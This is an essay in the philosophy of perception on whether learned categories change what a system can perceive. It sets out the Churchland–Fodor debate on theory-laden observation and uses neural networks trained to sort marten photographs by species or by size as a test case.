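# Do learned categories determine what a system can perceive? The strong and weak theses about the plasticity of perception

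## The two theses and what would separate them

People and machines can both learn new categories, and they then classify what is in front of them differently. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether this learning changes perception itself. Some hold that the learner comes to perceive kinds of objects it could not perceive before, while others hold that it perceives the same things and has only learned new ways to sort and report them. The dispute developed in the philosophy of science, and there is a closely related one in the study of language. Artificial neural networks offer a new way to test it, because an experimenter can train the same network twice on the same pictures and change only the categories.

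Suppose two learners have identical cameras and the same collection of wildlife photographs. A trainer teaches one to sort the photographs by species and the other to sort them by size, as small, medium or large. The collection includes pine martens and stone martens, two cat-sized relatives of the weasel that look much alike, except that the pine marten has a creamy yellow throat patch and the stone marten a white one. The species learner has had to put them in different categories, while the size learner has always labelled both "medium". Each learner then encounters a new pine marten and a new stone marten of exactly the same size.

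Everyone agrees that the species learner will give two different names and the size learner will answer "medium" both times. The dispute is about what happens before they answer.

The *strong thesis* is that a learner's acquired categories determine which kinds of objects it can perceive. This combines two claims. The first is that a learner without the category cannot perceive the kind, so the two martens look alike to the size learner and a longer look will not help. The second is that acquiring the category makes the kind perceivable, so lessons in species would let the size learner see the difference. The philosopher Paul Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, describes physics students in these terms. Most memorise Newton's laws and go on perceiving moving bodies much as before, but the few who practise applying the laws come to perceive a pattern "hitherto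 invisible to them".

The *weak thesis* is that learned categories affect only how a system describes and communicates what it perceives. The size learner perceives the yellow throat and the white one just as well as the species learner does, but none of its answers depend on them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1988), in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, raises the possibility that people who have trained themselves to identify sounds by their frequency may have learned only "a different way of labeling" what they hear.

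An *intermediate thesis* holds that acquired categories change how easily a system perceives differences without determining which differences it can perceive. On this view, the size learner can tell the martens apart, but it makes more mistakes than the species learner or needs a better photograph.

Fodor (1984) came close to the two-learner case in an earlier paper, *Observation Reconsidered*. He proposed that two organisms given the same stimulation will generally observe the same things, however much their theories differ, provided they have the same perceptual psychology. The two learners start with the same perceptual psychology, but months of sorting by species or by size might change it, and then Fodor's principle would no longer cover them. The theses disagree about whether such training reaches perception.

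The learners' ordinary answers cannot distinguish the three theses, since all three predict "medium, medium". An experimenter needs a measure that doesn't depend on the trained answer, as well as some controls. Fodor set three conditions for anyone who thinks that studying music theory changes how music sounds. The change must be in hearing, not in knowledge about music; the theory must cause it, not hours of listening; and someone who studied acoustics instead should end up hearing music in yet another way. The two-learner design controls for exposure, because both learners have seen the same photographs, and it compares rival systems of categories. The experimenter can also run the test in reverse by showing both learners two pine martens, one a third longer than the other. The strong thesis then predicts that the species learner will miss the difference. If each learner fails where the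 other succeeds, the experimenter can rule out the explanation that one of them is just better at looking, but must still show that the change is in perception, which is harder.

### Three senses of "perceiving a kind"

Part of the difficulty is that "perceiving pine martens" can mean at least three things. A learner *singles out* a pine marten when it separates the animal from its surroundings, such as a background of leaves, and it can show this by tracing the outline. It *discriminates* pine martens when it tells them from other things, and it can show this without naming anything, by choosing the odd one out of three photographs. It *recognises* a pine marten when it identifies the animal as one of that kind, usually by giving a label.

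The strong thesis is almost true by definition if perceiving means recognising. To recognise a pine marten is to place it in the category of pine martens, and a learner without the category cannot do this. The philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson relied on this point about the word "see" in *Patterns of Discovery*, first published in 1958. He wrote that we would not say a man had seen a bacillus unless he knew what a bacillus was, "except in the sense in which an infant could see a bacillus" (Hanson, 1965). We need no experiment to establish that the infant fails to recognise the bacillus. The more interesting question is what the infant can do in the remaining sense of "see".

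I say "very nearly" would be too generous to the claim that acquiring a category is enough.

Even for recognising, that claim is often false. A birdwatcher may know from a field guide that marsh tits and willow tits are separate species and use both names correctly in conversation, yet be unable to tell the birds apart on a branch. Shea (2024), in the encyclopedia article *Concepts*, notes a matching ambiguity in "pick out". The birdwatcher's concept picks out willow tits in the sense that it refers to them, even when the birdwatcher applies it to the wrong birds.

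Shea's article also helps distinguish categories from concepts. A *category* is any grouping that a learner treats as one kind, with or without a word for it. A *concept* is a category that the learner can also use in thought, for example to draw inferences. English speakers hear a categorical difference between /r/ and /l/ without needing a concept of either sound. The strong thesis is about categories, so it covers learners that have no language and perhaps no thoughts.

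The strong thesis is not true by definition for discriminating. A learner that has never grouped martens by species might pick the white-throated animal as the odd one out at the first attempt, or it might guess. The same is true of singling out. Kuhn, whose machine is discussed below, mentions the puzzle in which a child looks for animals hidden in a drawing of shrubbery. The child looks for shapes like those of animals he knows, and once he has found them, they no longer blend into the leaves. Familiar categories evidently help him there, but a child who had never seen a heron might still be able to separate one from an empty sky.

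### What a trained network is

A *network* is a calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A photograph enters as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each dot in each colour. The calculation proceeds in steps called *layers*. Each layer forms many weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple rule to each sum (commonly, replacing negative values with zero) and passes the new list on. In symbols, a layer turns its input *x* into *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* holds the weights, *b* holds adjustable constants and *f* is the simple rule. The list *h* is the network's *representation* of the photograph at that layer. At the end, a *readout* turns the last representation into a score for each permitted answer, and the network gives the answer with the highest score.

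A *training label* is the correct answer that a trainer attaches to a photograph, such as "pine marten" or "medium". During training, a program compares the network's scores with the label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Over many photographs, the network's answers gradually become correct. The species learner and the size learner start as identical copies of one network and train on the same photographs with different labels, so they end up with different weights.

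One can treat a representation as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry in the list, so that photographs with similar representations lie close together. In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described a machine that would work this way, which he had only begun to build. It would turn a string of digits into a point in a "quality space", and if someone told it which strings belonged together, it could design its own transformations to draw them into clusters. Kuhn meant it as a model of how a boy called Johnny learns to tell swans, geese and ducks apart in one afternoon, as his father points to birds and corrects him.

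Kuhn's account of Johnny does not quite match his more general claims. Before the walk, Kuhn suggested, the boy's visual processing highlighted the differences among swans as much as those between swans and geese. By the end, the length and curve of the neck stood out and other features had receded. So the difference between swans and geese was already available to Johnny, and the lesson only made it more prominent, which is the intermediate thesis. Elsewhere in the essay Kuhn asserts the strong thesis, that people can learn to discriminate colours or patterns that were indistinguishable to them before training, but Johnny's story does not support it.

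A little arithmetic shows how the three theses come apart inside a network. Suppose that one entry in the representation carries whatever the network registers about the throat patch:

*r* = *wx* + noise

Here *x* is 0 for a white throat and 1 for a yellow one, *w* is the weight on the throat after training, and the noise is random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average values of *r* for the two species are *d* = *w*/0.5 standard deviations apart. If the species are equally common and the noise follows a bell curve, the best possible judge using only *r* will name the species correctly with probability Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The weights in the table are invented, but they show the pattern each thesis predicts.

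| Thesis | Size learner before lessons in species | Size learner after lessons in species |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | *w* = 0, 50% correct (guessing) | *w* = 1, 84% correct |
| Intermediate | *w* = 0.5, 69% correct | *w* = 1, 84% correct |
| Weak | *w* = 1, 84% correct | *w* = 1, 84% correct; only the readout changes |

The noise matters in this example because without it, a later layer could amplify a faint difference to full strength, and any weight above zero would work equally well. The strong and intermediate theses are also harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. A weight of 0.01 gives 50.4 per cent correct, and distinguishing that from guessing would take tens of thousands of trials.

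Experimenters rarely know which entry of a representation to look at, so they use a *probe*. They freeze the network's weights, run photographs through it, record the representation at a chosen layer, and train a simple classifier to tell pine martens from stone martens using the recorded representations alone. If the classifier succeeds on new photographs, that layer contains information that distinguishes the two species, though the network may not use it.

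Hanson would have objected to using networks as evidence about perception. Hanson wrote that robots and electric eyes are blind, however efficiently they react to light, because seeing is an experience and involves knowing things about what one sees. Networks can be evidence about singling out, discriminating and recognising only if those words name capacities, which a system may have without experiencing anything. A result about networks therefore leaves open how martens look to a person who has never learned the difference.

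### Earlier versions of the dispute

Philosophers of science took up the question because they were worried about evidence. If what scientists observe depends on the theories they hold, they cannot use observation as a neutral test between theories. Hanson, who introduced the phrase "theory-laden", imagined two astronomers watching the dawn together, Johannes Kepler, who held that the sun stood still, and Tycho Brahe, who held that the earth did. Hanson argued that in one sense they see different things, and that a layman looking at an X-ray tube "must learn physics before he can see what the physicist sees". Although this sounds like the strong thesis, he also granted that Kepler and Tycho could draw identical sketches of the dawn, so the difference he had in mind looks like one of recognition. Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, complains that Hanson conflates the visual stimulation,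 which the astronomers share, with how each of them interprets it. Kuhn (1962), in *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, cited an actual experiment, in which people looked briefly at playing cards, some of them anomalous. At first they saw only the ordinary types of card. Once they had acquired the extra categories, they could identify the anomalous cards whenever they had long enough to identify any card at all. Because the experiment tested identification, it cannot show whether the viewers had at first missed the odd features or had perceived them and still chosen a familiar name. The worry about evidence has since faded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026), philosophers have largely given up the hope of a pure observational basis for science and accept that theory and data are usefully intertwined. This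 does not settle whether learned categories determine what a system can perceive.

A parallel dispute about language concerns the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, named after the linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. The textbook chapter *My language limits my thoughts* distinguishes a strong version, on which a person's language determines and even restricts how that person thinks, from a weak version, on which language only influences it. Wolff and Holmes (2010), in *Linguistic relativity*, reviewed research on motion, colour, number and several other domains. They found no support for the idea that language determines the basic categories of thought or overwrites existing distinctions, but they did find support for more modest effects. This is evidence against the strong claim about language, but much weaker evidence against the strong thesis about perception, because a learner can have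 categories without words. The terms are also used differently. Simply Psychology's *Sapir–Whorf Hypothesis (Linguistic Relativity Hypothesis)* reports a division by Miller and McNeill (1969) in which even the "weak" version says that language affects perception, which the weak thesis about categories denies. Because "strong" and "weak" have no settled meaning across these literatures, from here on they have only the meanings defined with the two martens.

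## Churchland's argument and Fodor's reply

Churchland (1979), in *The plasticity of perception*, a chapter of his book *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind*, described perception as "the conceptual exploitation of the natural information contained in our sensations". He thought that sensations carry a vast amount of information about the world, and that people waste most of it because they lack the concepts to use it. People get their concepts largely from their language, so a child who learns to talk also learns to perceive as the surrounding adults do. A child in another culture, or one who grew up with better science, might learn to perceive differently.

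Churchland meant this partly as a proposal for schools. Fodor quotes, with open horror, a passage about children who grew up speaking the language of physics. On the beach they listen to compression waves in the air, while other children hear the roar of the surf. At sunset they observe the incoming light shift towards longer wavelengths.

On this view, the learner that sorts martens by size wastes information. Throat colour affects its sensations, or whatever a network has in their place, but the learner has no category that makes use of the difference. Much of the disagreement between Churchland and Fodor is about whether such a learner already perceives the difference.

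### Seeing heat and feeling caloric

Churchland used a thought experiment to answer the possible objection that a word like "hot" simply names a sensation, so nobody could learn to observe anything else by touching a kettle. Carrillo Canán and Vásquez Recinos (2006) retell it in detail in *Qualia and Meaning*. It describes beings who are just like us except that their eyes respond only to far infrared radiation, which warm objects give off, and their skin has no sense of temperature. The world presumably looks to them as it looks to us in a black-and-white infrared photograph, with hot things white and cold things black. They speak English without the colour words. Their children learn "hot" and "cold" by looking, and grow up with our ordinary beliefs about temperature, such as that food keeps better in a cold place.

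If words for observable things get their meaning from the sensations that go with them, we must translate these people's word "hot" as "white" and conclude that they believe food keeps better in black places. Nearly everything they say about temperature would then be false, although they cook and refrigerate their food as successfully as we do. Brown points out in *How to Revive Empiricism* that their philosophers could equally translate our "white" as "hot" and conclude that we think snow is hot. It is more sensible to translate their "hot" as our "hot" and accept that the sensation does not fix the meaning. Brown concludes that different sensations can prompt the same concept, and that the same sensation can prompt different concepts.

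Churchland went further and concluded that an observation word gets its meaning from the network of beliefs it belongs to. That does not follow, as Fodor objected, because "white" may get its meaning from its connection with white things, whatever sensations or beliefs come with it. This would also explain why the infrared beings' "hot" means hot, since hot things cause them to say it.

Carrillo Canán and Vásquez Recinos doubt even the claim that sensations contribute nothing to meaning. A person who feels chilly may say "come close to me because you are warm" just for the pleasure of feeling warm. One of the infrared beings might say it to avoid dying of cold, but never for that pleasure. The two speakers want warmth for different reasons, but it is less clear that they mean different things by "warm".

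The infrared beings share our concepts but have different senses, so they are a poor match for the case of the species learner and the size learner, where the senses are the same and the categories differ. A second thought experiment, which Churchland used again in 1988, is closer. He imagines a community whose members believe that objects contain a fluid called caloric, held in them under pressure. They think that fires and friction release it, that it flows from high pressure to low, and that water freezes when the pressure drops far enough. When they touch a simmering kettle, they judge that it has a high caloric pressure as immediately as we judge that it is hot, without first feeling heat and then inferring the pressure. Caloric does not exist, so they make all their observations of temperature in terms of a false theory.

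### Encapsulated perception

Fodor answered the 1979 book with a theory of how perception works. He agreed with Churchland that perceiving involves inference. The pattern of light on the retina is always compatible with many arrangements of objects, so the visual system needs assumptions about the world to select one.

His main example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, which consists of two equal lines, one ending in ordinary arrowheads and the other in fins that spread away from the line. The line with spreading fins looks longer. According to the textbook explanation that Fodor used, the visual system interprets the figures as the corners of solid objects. The line with arrowheads becomes an outside corner that juts towards the viewer, and the other becomes an inside corner that recedes. The size of an object is roughly its distance multiplied by the angle it takes up in the eye:

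*S* ≈ *Dθ*

The two lines take up the same angle *θ*, so if the visual system assigns a greater distance *D* to the receding one, it must also assign it a greater length *S*.

Yet someone who has measured the lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer. The visual system evidently uses information about corners and distances but cannot use the viewer's knowledge that the lines match. Fodor called this *encapsulation*, meaning that perceptual processing cannot draw on most of what the perceiver believes. He called an encapsulated system a *module*.

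Fodor illustrated the idea with speech. A hearer has to turn a stream of sound into a sentence. Fodor suggested that the module for this task uses only the sound and a stored grammar of the language, not the hearer's expectations. If a philosophy lecturer suddenly says that Piglet gave Pooh a nudge, the audience will be puzzled, but they will hear the sentence correctly.

The output of a module is a judgement about how things appear, in a restricted vocabulary that might include "red" but not "proton". Other processes, which can draw on everything the person knows, then accept or correct that judgement. This is how a line can look longer to someone who firmly believes it is not. According to *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability* (McCauley and Henrich, 2006), Fodor had earlier allowed the visual module to identify everyday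 kinds with a characteristic shape, such as tables, but not more general kinds such as furniture. So Fodor thought that perception has a limited stock of categories and that learning a scientific theory does not add to it.

Belief might still influence perception in two ways. In *synchronic penetration*, belief affects perception at the moment of perceiving, as it would if learning that two lines are equal made them look equal. In *diachronic penetration*, the influence builds up through long training. McCauley and Henrich count effects within seconds as synchronic and effects that emerge over weeks or more as diachronic, with no sharp line between them. The Müller-Lyer illusion persists even when people know the lines are equal, but this is evidence only against synchronic penetration. Fodor conceded that there must be some diachronic penetration, since children in China grow up speaking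 Chinese and must learn its grammar from what they hear.

This concession grants the strong thesis for one class of objects, speech. Fodor observed that nouns have no sound in common, so a hearer can pick them out only by knowing which words of the language are nouns. He still counted such grammatical properties as observable. The categories a hearer has acquired therefore determine which kinds of thing the hearer can perceive in speech. Fodor's defence was that learning may reshape perception only within narrow limits, perhaps innate ones, that would include grammar but exclude physics.

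### The exchange of 1988

Churchland began his reply by arguing that encapsulation would not make observation neutral even if it existed. If everyone is born with the same unchangeable assumptions, they will agree, but what they agree on may be false. He called this "a universal dogmatism". Fodor answered that agreement was what he had wanted to explain. The built-in assumptions concern matters such as how solid objects project onto the retina, and very few scientific disputes are about that. Both points may be right, but to find out whether categories change perception, we have to look at Churchland's evidence.

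#### Ambiguous figures

The duck-rabbit is a drawing that viewers can see as either animal, and the Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to face one way and then the other. Churchland wrote that people quickly learn to flip such figures at will by changing their assumptions about the object. His most striking case uses a folded card of a single colour, standing upright so that one inside face is slightly in shadow. If you close one eye and imagine the fold as nearest to you, the card seems to change shape. The shaded face also seems to change colour, because a shadow no longer accounts for the contrast.

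Fodor replied that viewers flip the figures by moving their eyes. The flip happens automatically when they look at the right spot, and believing that the drawing is a duck does not help. He compared this with a man who boasts that he can choose his heart rate but does it by touching his toes a hundred times. With the card, the viewer has some choice about the shape, but the colour then follows automatically. Fodor admitted that attention, which he called "a wild card", might also flip a figure. Even so, nobody can decide which drawings are ambiguous or what the alternatives will be.

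Fodor has the stronger argument. Flipping figures show that one drawing can look two different ways, which he never denied. They would support the strong thesis if people who had never learned about ducks could not see the duck in the duck-rabbit, wherever on the drawing they looked, but neither Fodor nor Churchland considers such people.

#### The origin of the Müller-Lyer illusion

Churchland thought Fodor had chosen a bad example. If the textbook explanation is right, the Müller-Lyer illusion is a by-product of years of learning to judge size and distance, so people who grew up in very different surroundings should be free of it. McCauley and Henrich later pointed to evidence that neither philosopher had discussed. Segall, Campbell and Herskovits (1966) had studied the illusion in seventeen cultures and reported that in some of them most people were virtually immune.

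That evidence now looks doubtful. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the illusion is almost certainly not a product of culture. It occurs in other animals, with figures that contain no straight lines, in senses other than sight, and in people who were blind from birth and later gained sight. The cultural data are also inconsistent. Early in the twentieth century, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found a stronger illusion among the Urális and Sholagas, who lived in the jungles of India, than among English people. If Amir and Firestone are right, Churchland can no longer use this illusion to support his case. Fodor would have to give up the textbook explanation based on experience with corners, but his argument depends only on the fact that the illusion persists.

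Even good evidence of cultural differences would have shown the effects of exposure. A child who grows up among right-angled walls need not learn to classify them. McCauley and Henrich argue that Fodor must rule out the effects of both exposure and explicit theory, since either could make observers from different backgrounds see different things. They are right about Fodor's aim, which was to explain how scientists with different histories can agree. But a defender of the strong thesis has to show that categories, rather than exposure alone, change perception.

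#### Inverting lenses

People who wear lenses that turn the visual world upside down are badly disoriented at first, and understanding how the lenses work doesn't help. After about a week of ordinary activity, they can get around again and report that the world no longer looks inverted. When they take the lenses off, they are briefly disoriented again. Churchland concluded that practice can reshape some of the deepest assumptions in vision.

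Fodor admitted that this was a shock to his theory "at first blush". But bodies grow, so every animal has to keep adjusting the link between where it sees a thing and where it must reach to touch it. Adapting to inverting lenses probably uses the same mechanism. In support, he cited experiments by Held and Bossom (1961) in which organisms that could move themselves around adapted smoothly, while those that the experimenters wheeled around adapted very little. He challenged Churchland to find plasticity where there is no biological reason to expect it, for example in someone who has studied physics.

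Whether Churchland or Fodor is right about the mechanism, the inverting lenses are poor evidence for the strong thesis. The wearer learns to reach down for objects that appear to be higher up, but still sorts what they see into the same categories, such as cups, doors and faces.

Churchland also protested that Fodor was attacking a view nobody held. A scientist's perception changes through long practice in using a theory, not the moment he adopts it. Fodor replied that the psychologists of the "New Look" movement had claimed exactly such rapid effects. He wrote of slow effects that "nobody knows what's going on in the diachronic case". He needed only enough stability for observers with ordinary differences in training to agree on what they saw. Training that merely sharpened people's eyes or ears would be a failure of encapsulation, but he said it need not worry anyone interested in scientific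 knowledge. Fodor could therefore have accepted the intermediate thesis with almost no change to his position.

Ishida and Tsugita, in *Two Dimensions of Perceptual Theory Ladenness*, give Fodor a further argument. Beliefs can change in an instant, so if perception changes only over weeks, the explanation probably lies in physiology. They compare this to someone whose eyesight sharpens during a long stay on the Mongolian grassland. The argument is reasonable for beliefs, but it doesn't carry over to categories. Learners often acquire a category slowly, by sorting many examples and correcting their mistakes, so if categories caused the changes in perception, we would expect those changes to be slow too.

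#### Reading

Churchland gave reading as one example of successful long training. People have learned to perceive speech with their eyes and, in Braille, with their fingers, and some musicians can see music on the page, although eyes and fingers did not evolve for any of this.

Fodor answered that eyes did not evolve for perceiving cars either. He held that readers, like car spotters, make trained inferences from shapes, colours and sequences that everyone can see, and he asked in what way illiterate people's vision is supposed to be impaired. An experimenter could investigate this by comparing readers and non-readers on a task that involves letters but no naming, such as picking the odd letter out of a group.

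However, Fodor's reply is hard to reconcile with what he had written about speech. He held that people who learn a language come to perceive its words and grammar by ear, but that people who learn to read only infer the words from the shapes. He could say that humans have an innate module for language but not for print. That would explain how the two skills begin, but it would not show that someone who has read fluently for thirty years still sees only shapes.

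#### Descending pathways

Churchland's remaining evidence came from anatomy. Signals from the eye reach the visual cortex through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus. Churchland reported that more nerve fibres run from the cortex down to this relay than from the relay up to the cortex. In birds, some fibres run from the brain back to the eye. They make up only about 1 per cent of the optic nerve, but birds with damage to them are worse at telling seeds from other specks in dim light.

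Fodor said he didn't know what these pathways are for, but that if beliefs do not penetrate perception, the pathways are not there to let them do so. The experiment with birds shows a little more than he allowed, namely that the descending fibres help with discrimination, but it doesn't show what information they carry. A signal that only made the eye more sensitive in poor light could have the same effect without any contribution from the bird's categories.

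### Musical training and Fodor's three tests

Churchland regarded music as his least controversial example. Good students of music theory can eventually name a note when they hear it, and they follow the structure of a piece in a way that untrained listeners cannot. He thought that people could just as easily learn to recognise sounds by their frequency, and that this would let them hear more of what is going on around them. Suppose that the hum of a car drops from 262 cycles per second to 220 as it passes. The car's speed *v*, as a fraction of the speed of sound *c*, is

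*v*/*c* = (262 − 220)/(262 + 220) ≈ 0.087

Sound travels at about 740 miles per hour, so the car is going about 65. Churchland wrote that the speeds of unseen objects would often be "but a quick inference away". His wording rather supports Fodor's view that the extra knowledge came from inference.

Fodor replied that Churchland had assumed rather than proved that the effects of musical training are perceptual. His three conditions for proving this can serve as tests in an experiment. Three groups would listen to the same recordings for the same number of hours. One group would also study music theory, another acoustics, and the third would only listen. Before and after, everyone would hear sounds in sets of three and pick the odd one out, without naming anything.

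- The music students have to get better at picking the odd sound, and not only at answering questions about music.
- If *G* is a group's average gain in accuracy, then *G*(music) must be greater than *G*(listening only), which rules out exposure as the whole cause.
- The music students should gain more than the acoustics students on some sounds, and the acoustics students should gain more on others.

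The requirement about rival theories is harder to test than it looks, because rival categories may differ only in their labels. "Middle C" and "262 cycles per second", for example, name the same note. If two systems of categories have the same boundaries, even the strong thesis gives no reason to expect their users to hear differently. The experimenter therefore needs sounds that the two systems group differently. In standard tuning, tones of 257 and 265 cycles per second are both closest to C, while a tone of 273 is closest to C sharp. A student taught frequencies would learn three equally spaced answers for these tones, while a student taught only the names of the notes would learn two.

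The strong thesis predicts that the student of note names will hear no difference between 257 and 265. The intermediate thesis predicts that the student will find them harder to tell apart than 265 and 273. On the weak thesis, neither kind of lesson changes which tones a student can tell apart, even if the students name them differently.

Churchland had no results of this kind. Fodor doubted that musical training would pass any of the tests, and said that attempts to find similar effects of language on colour perception had had little success. Philosophers still disagree about what causes slow perceptual change. Burnston (2021), in *Perceptual Learning, Categorical Perception, and Cognitive Permeation*, argues that beliefs do not penetrate perception even when people are learning to perceive categories.

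Fodor's tests check whether a *theory* changes perception, which is more than the strong thesis requires. The species learner has no theory of martens; it has only seen labeled photographs. An experimenter could adapt the tests to categories by adding a third marten learner that had seen the same photographs without labels.

### One sensation, many frameworks

Churchland did not think he had to win the argument about encapsulation. Even if perceptual processing is completely rigid, up to and including sensations, something must still turn a sensation into a judgement, because a sensation is neither true nor false. People can learn to do this in indefinitely many ways. The caloric community has the same sensation as we do when touching the kettle, but they judge that it is under high pressure and we judge that it is hot. Churchland added that his 1979 book had assumed that sensations stay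 much the same, and that he had been interested in the plasticity of the concepts with which people respond to them.

An object *x* produces a sensation *s*(*x*), and a learned habit *g* turns that sensation into the perceiver's judgement, *g*(*s*(*x*)). The fallback position keeps *s* fixed and lets *g* vary. This matches the weak thesis, which describes the two marten learners as having the same representation but different readouts. An experimenter could build this arrangement by freezing a network's weights and training two readouts on the same representation, one for species and one for size.

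If two objects produce the same sensation, so that *s*(*x*) = *s*(*y*), then *g*(*s*(*x*)) = *g*(*s*(*y*)) for every possible *g*, so new concepts cannot separate things that sensation does not already separate. Churchland accepted something very close to this when he wrote that a person truly observes a feature only if the feature exists and the person's senses respond to it reliably. If the size learner's sensations are the same for yellow and white throats, then no new set of concepts will help while those sensations stay fixed. If they differ, the information needed to tell the martens apart was there before the lessons began. On the fallback, then, learning the category lets the learner recognise pine martens, but it does not create the difference in sensation needed to discriminate them.

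Churchland cared more about judgement than sensation because scientists test theories against observations, and of the two, only judgements can contradict a theory. He also argued that every judgement applies concepts and that every concept gets its meaning from a network of beliefs, so every observation judgement depends on some theory. Fodor rejected this account of meaning, for the reason he had given about "white". Even if Churchland is right, his argument concerns what people judge, so it supports the strong thesis only if perceiving a kind means recognising it. Hardly anyone disputes that a perceiver needs the category to recognise a kind.

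#### Experiences and descriptions

Churchland imagined a philosopher in the caloric community, Jerry Caloric, who argues in Fodor's style. He puts one hand in a bucket of water at high caloric pressure and the other in a bucket at low pressure, then moves both to a third bucket at a pressure in between. The pressure there seems low to the first hand and high to the second, and knowing why doesn't dispel the illusion. Jerry Caloric concludes that theories have no effect on the perception of caloric pressure and that everyone must perceive the world as his community does. Churchland took this conclusion to be plainly false and inferred that the form of the argument was flawed.

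Fodor replied that the example confused changing people's experiences with changing their descriptions of them. If members of the community gave up caloric and came to believe that heat is the motion of molecules, they would describe the illusion in new words, but the water would still feel different to the two hands. Encapsulation was only supposed to protect the experience. Fodor added that some descriptions, such as "the dial is pointing to the 7", may also survive a change of theory, and that scientists can use those to compare results.

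The distinction is good, but it doesn't tell us how to classify a particular case. If a music student who used to say "a chord" now says "a diminished seventh", the experience may have changed, or only the description, and the student would say the same words either way. Churchland's examples mostly don't settle which has changed, and neither do Fodor's replies.

Fodor also refused to choose between sensations and judgements. He held that modules produce limited judgements about how things appear, which later processes turn into beliefs about how things are. The open question is whether learning can change these judgements of appearance. Churchland's fallback does not answer it, because it assumes fixed sensations and shows only that people can end up with different beliefs. Ishida and Tsugita raise a different objection to Fodor's account, that people want observation to inform them about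 the world, but a judgement such as "this stick looks bent" informs them only about how the stick looks.

#### One person with two theories

Churchland insisted that communication between people with different theories "was never the real problem". He imagined one person who has mastered two competing theories and learned a different way of perceiving the same part of the world with each. The problem is how this person, who understands both theories, can choose between them when every observation already presupposes one or the other.

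The example shows that rival systems of categories can cause trouble even when everyone understands each other. But it doesn't show that the trouble is in perception, because the person may be having one experience and privately describing it in two ways. Churchland simply stipulates that there are two ways of perceiving. The example is also awkward for the strong thesis, because if the person can switch between the theories, learning one set of categories has not made the kinds in the other invisible. A network with one representation and two readouts could do the same with martens, giving the species or the size as required. The most important case for the strong thesis is a learner that has only ever had one set of categories, and Churchland's bilingual theorist provides no evidence about that case.

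### Two kinds of plasticity

Rollins (1994) argues in *Deep Plasticity* that the two sides had confused different kinds of perceptual plasticity, and that attending to changes in how concepts are used can resolve their dispute. This seems right for much of the dispute. Churchland makes a strong case that people can learn to apply new concepts immediately to what they sense, and Fodor makes a strong case that some appearances do not change when beliefs do. Both claims can be true of the same person looking at the same pair of lines.

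DesAutels (1995), in *Two Types of Theories*, draws a more specific distinction between high-level cognitive theories, which people can modify directly, and low-level theories embodied in the perceiver, which they modify through training. She argues that Churchland's claims lose their significance for the theory of knowledge because he does not deal adequately with this difference. His examples show why. Someone who memorises Newton's laws acquires a high-level theory, but by Churchland's own account this usually leaves perception much as it was. Someone who adapts to inverting lenses changes at the low level without learning any science. Churchland wanted better science to make people better observers, so he needed cases in which the content of a high-level theory shapes the low-level ones. His physics students and musicians may be such cases, but he did not separate the effect of the theory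 from that of the practice.

Ishida and Tsugita conclude that theory probably affects perceptual judgement, within limits, and probably does not affect perceptual experience. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second rests largely on the failure of Churchland's examples. The two examples they examine most closely, ambiguous figures and inverting lenses, do not involve learning a new category, so these cases leave open whether months of sorting by species might change perceptual experience.

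A network trained on labelled photographs can help with this question because it has nothing corresponding to a high-level theory. It has no beliefs about martens to revise, and the labels affect it only by changing its weights. If training by species changed how its earlier layers responded to throats, and training by size on the same photographs did not, the categories would have affected processing well before the output. This effect would be diachronic, produced by training over time, so it would not be evidence against Fodor's claim that knowing the Müller-Lyer lines are equal does not make them look equal.

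## Where perception ends and judgement begins in a trained network

Suppose that training by species and training by size have left two networks with different representations of the same marten. Whether this is a difference in perception depends on which part of a network does the perceiving. A photograph *x* passes through *n* layers on its way to a label:

*x* → *h*₁ → *h*₂ → … → *h*ₙ → label

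One could define perception as ending at any point along this route. If perception includes the label, the size learner perceives two medium things where the species learner perceives two species, and the strong thesis is true by definition. If perception ends at *x*, the learners must perceive the same thing, because training doesn't change the numbers in a photograph. Ending it at *h*₁ favours the weak thesis almost as much, since the first layer of an image network usually detects little more than edges and patches of colour, which are useful for any kind of sorting.

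Published definitions disagree by about as much. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which sets out a taxonomy of cognitive abilities, counts detecting light and colour as low-level visual perception and understanding the meaning of a picture as high-level visual perception. Recognising a pine marten would presumably be perception on this scheme. *Are MLMs Trapped in the Visual Room?* (2025) divides the work by task. A model receives a picture or video *V* with a text *T*. It has to describe the scene, *S*, and decide whether the message is sarcastic, *y*:

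*P*(*y*, *S* | *V*, *T*) = *P*(*S* | *V*) · *P*(*y* | *S*, *V*, *T*)

Describing the scene is perception, and judging the sarcasm is cognition. The model has perceived correctly if its description is similar enough to a reference description. This is a sensible way to find out why a model missed the sarcasm, but it would prejudge the case of the martens, because a learner that perceived the yellow throat but had no word for it would leave it out and score as if it had not perceived it.

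### Drawing the line at a layer

Fodor drew the line between perception and belief by what information a process can access. He called the work of the encapsulated modules the fixation of appearances, and what the rest of the mind does with their output the fixation of belief. He counted the modules' outputs as judgements, so finding something like a judgement inside a network would not show that perception had ended.

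By Fodor's criterion, a plain image classifier has no border between perception and judgement. Each layer can use only its own weights and the numbers from the layer before it, and no later stage has access to a wider body of knowledge. The whole network therefore looks like one module whose output is "pine marten". Fodor would probably not have welcomed this result, because it would make "pine marten" an observational term that the network had learned.

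In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture. He argues that successive layers convert representations of particular examples into formats that tolerate more and more "nuisance variation", meaning differences that don't matter to the category. He uses this to explain a notorious passage in which John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene but "all and none of these at once". A late layer can respond alike to every sort of triangle without representing an impossible one. If the change from example to category is this gradual, we should expect no sharp border between layers, and it would be arbitrary to say that perception ends at layer six rather than layer seven.

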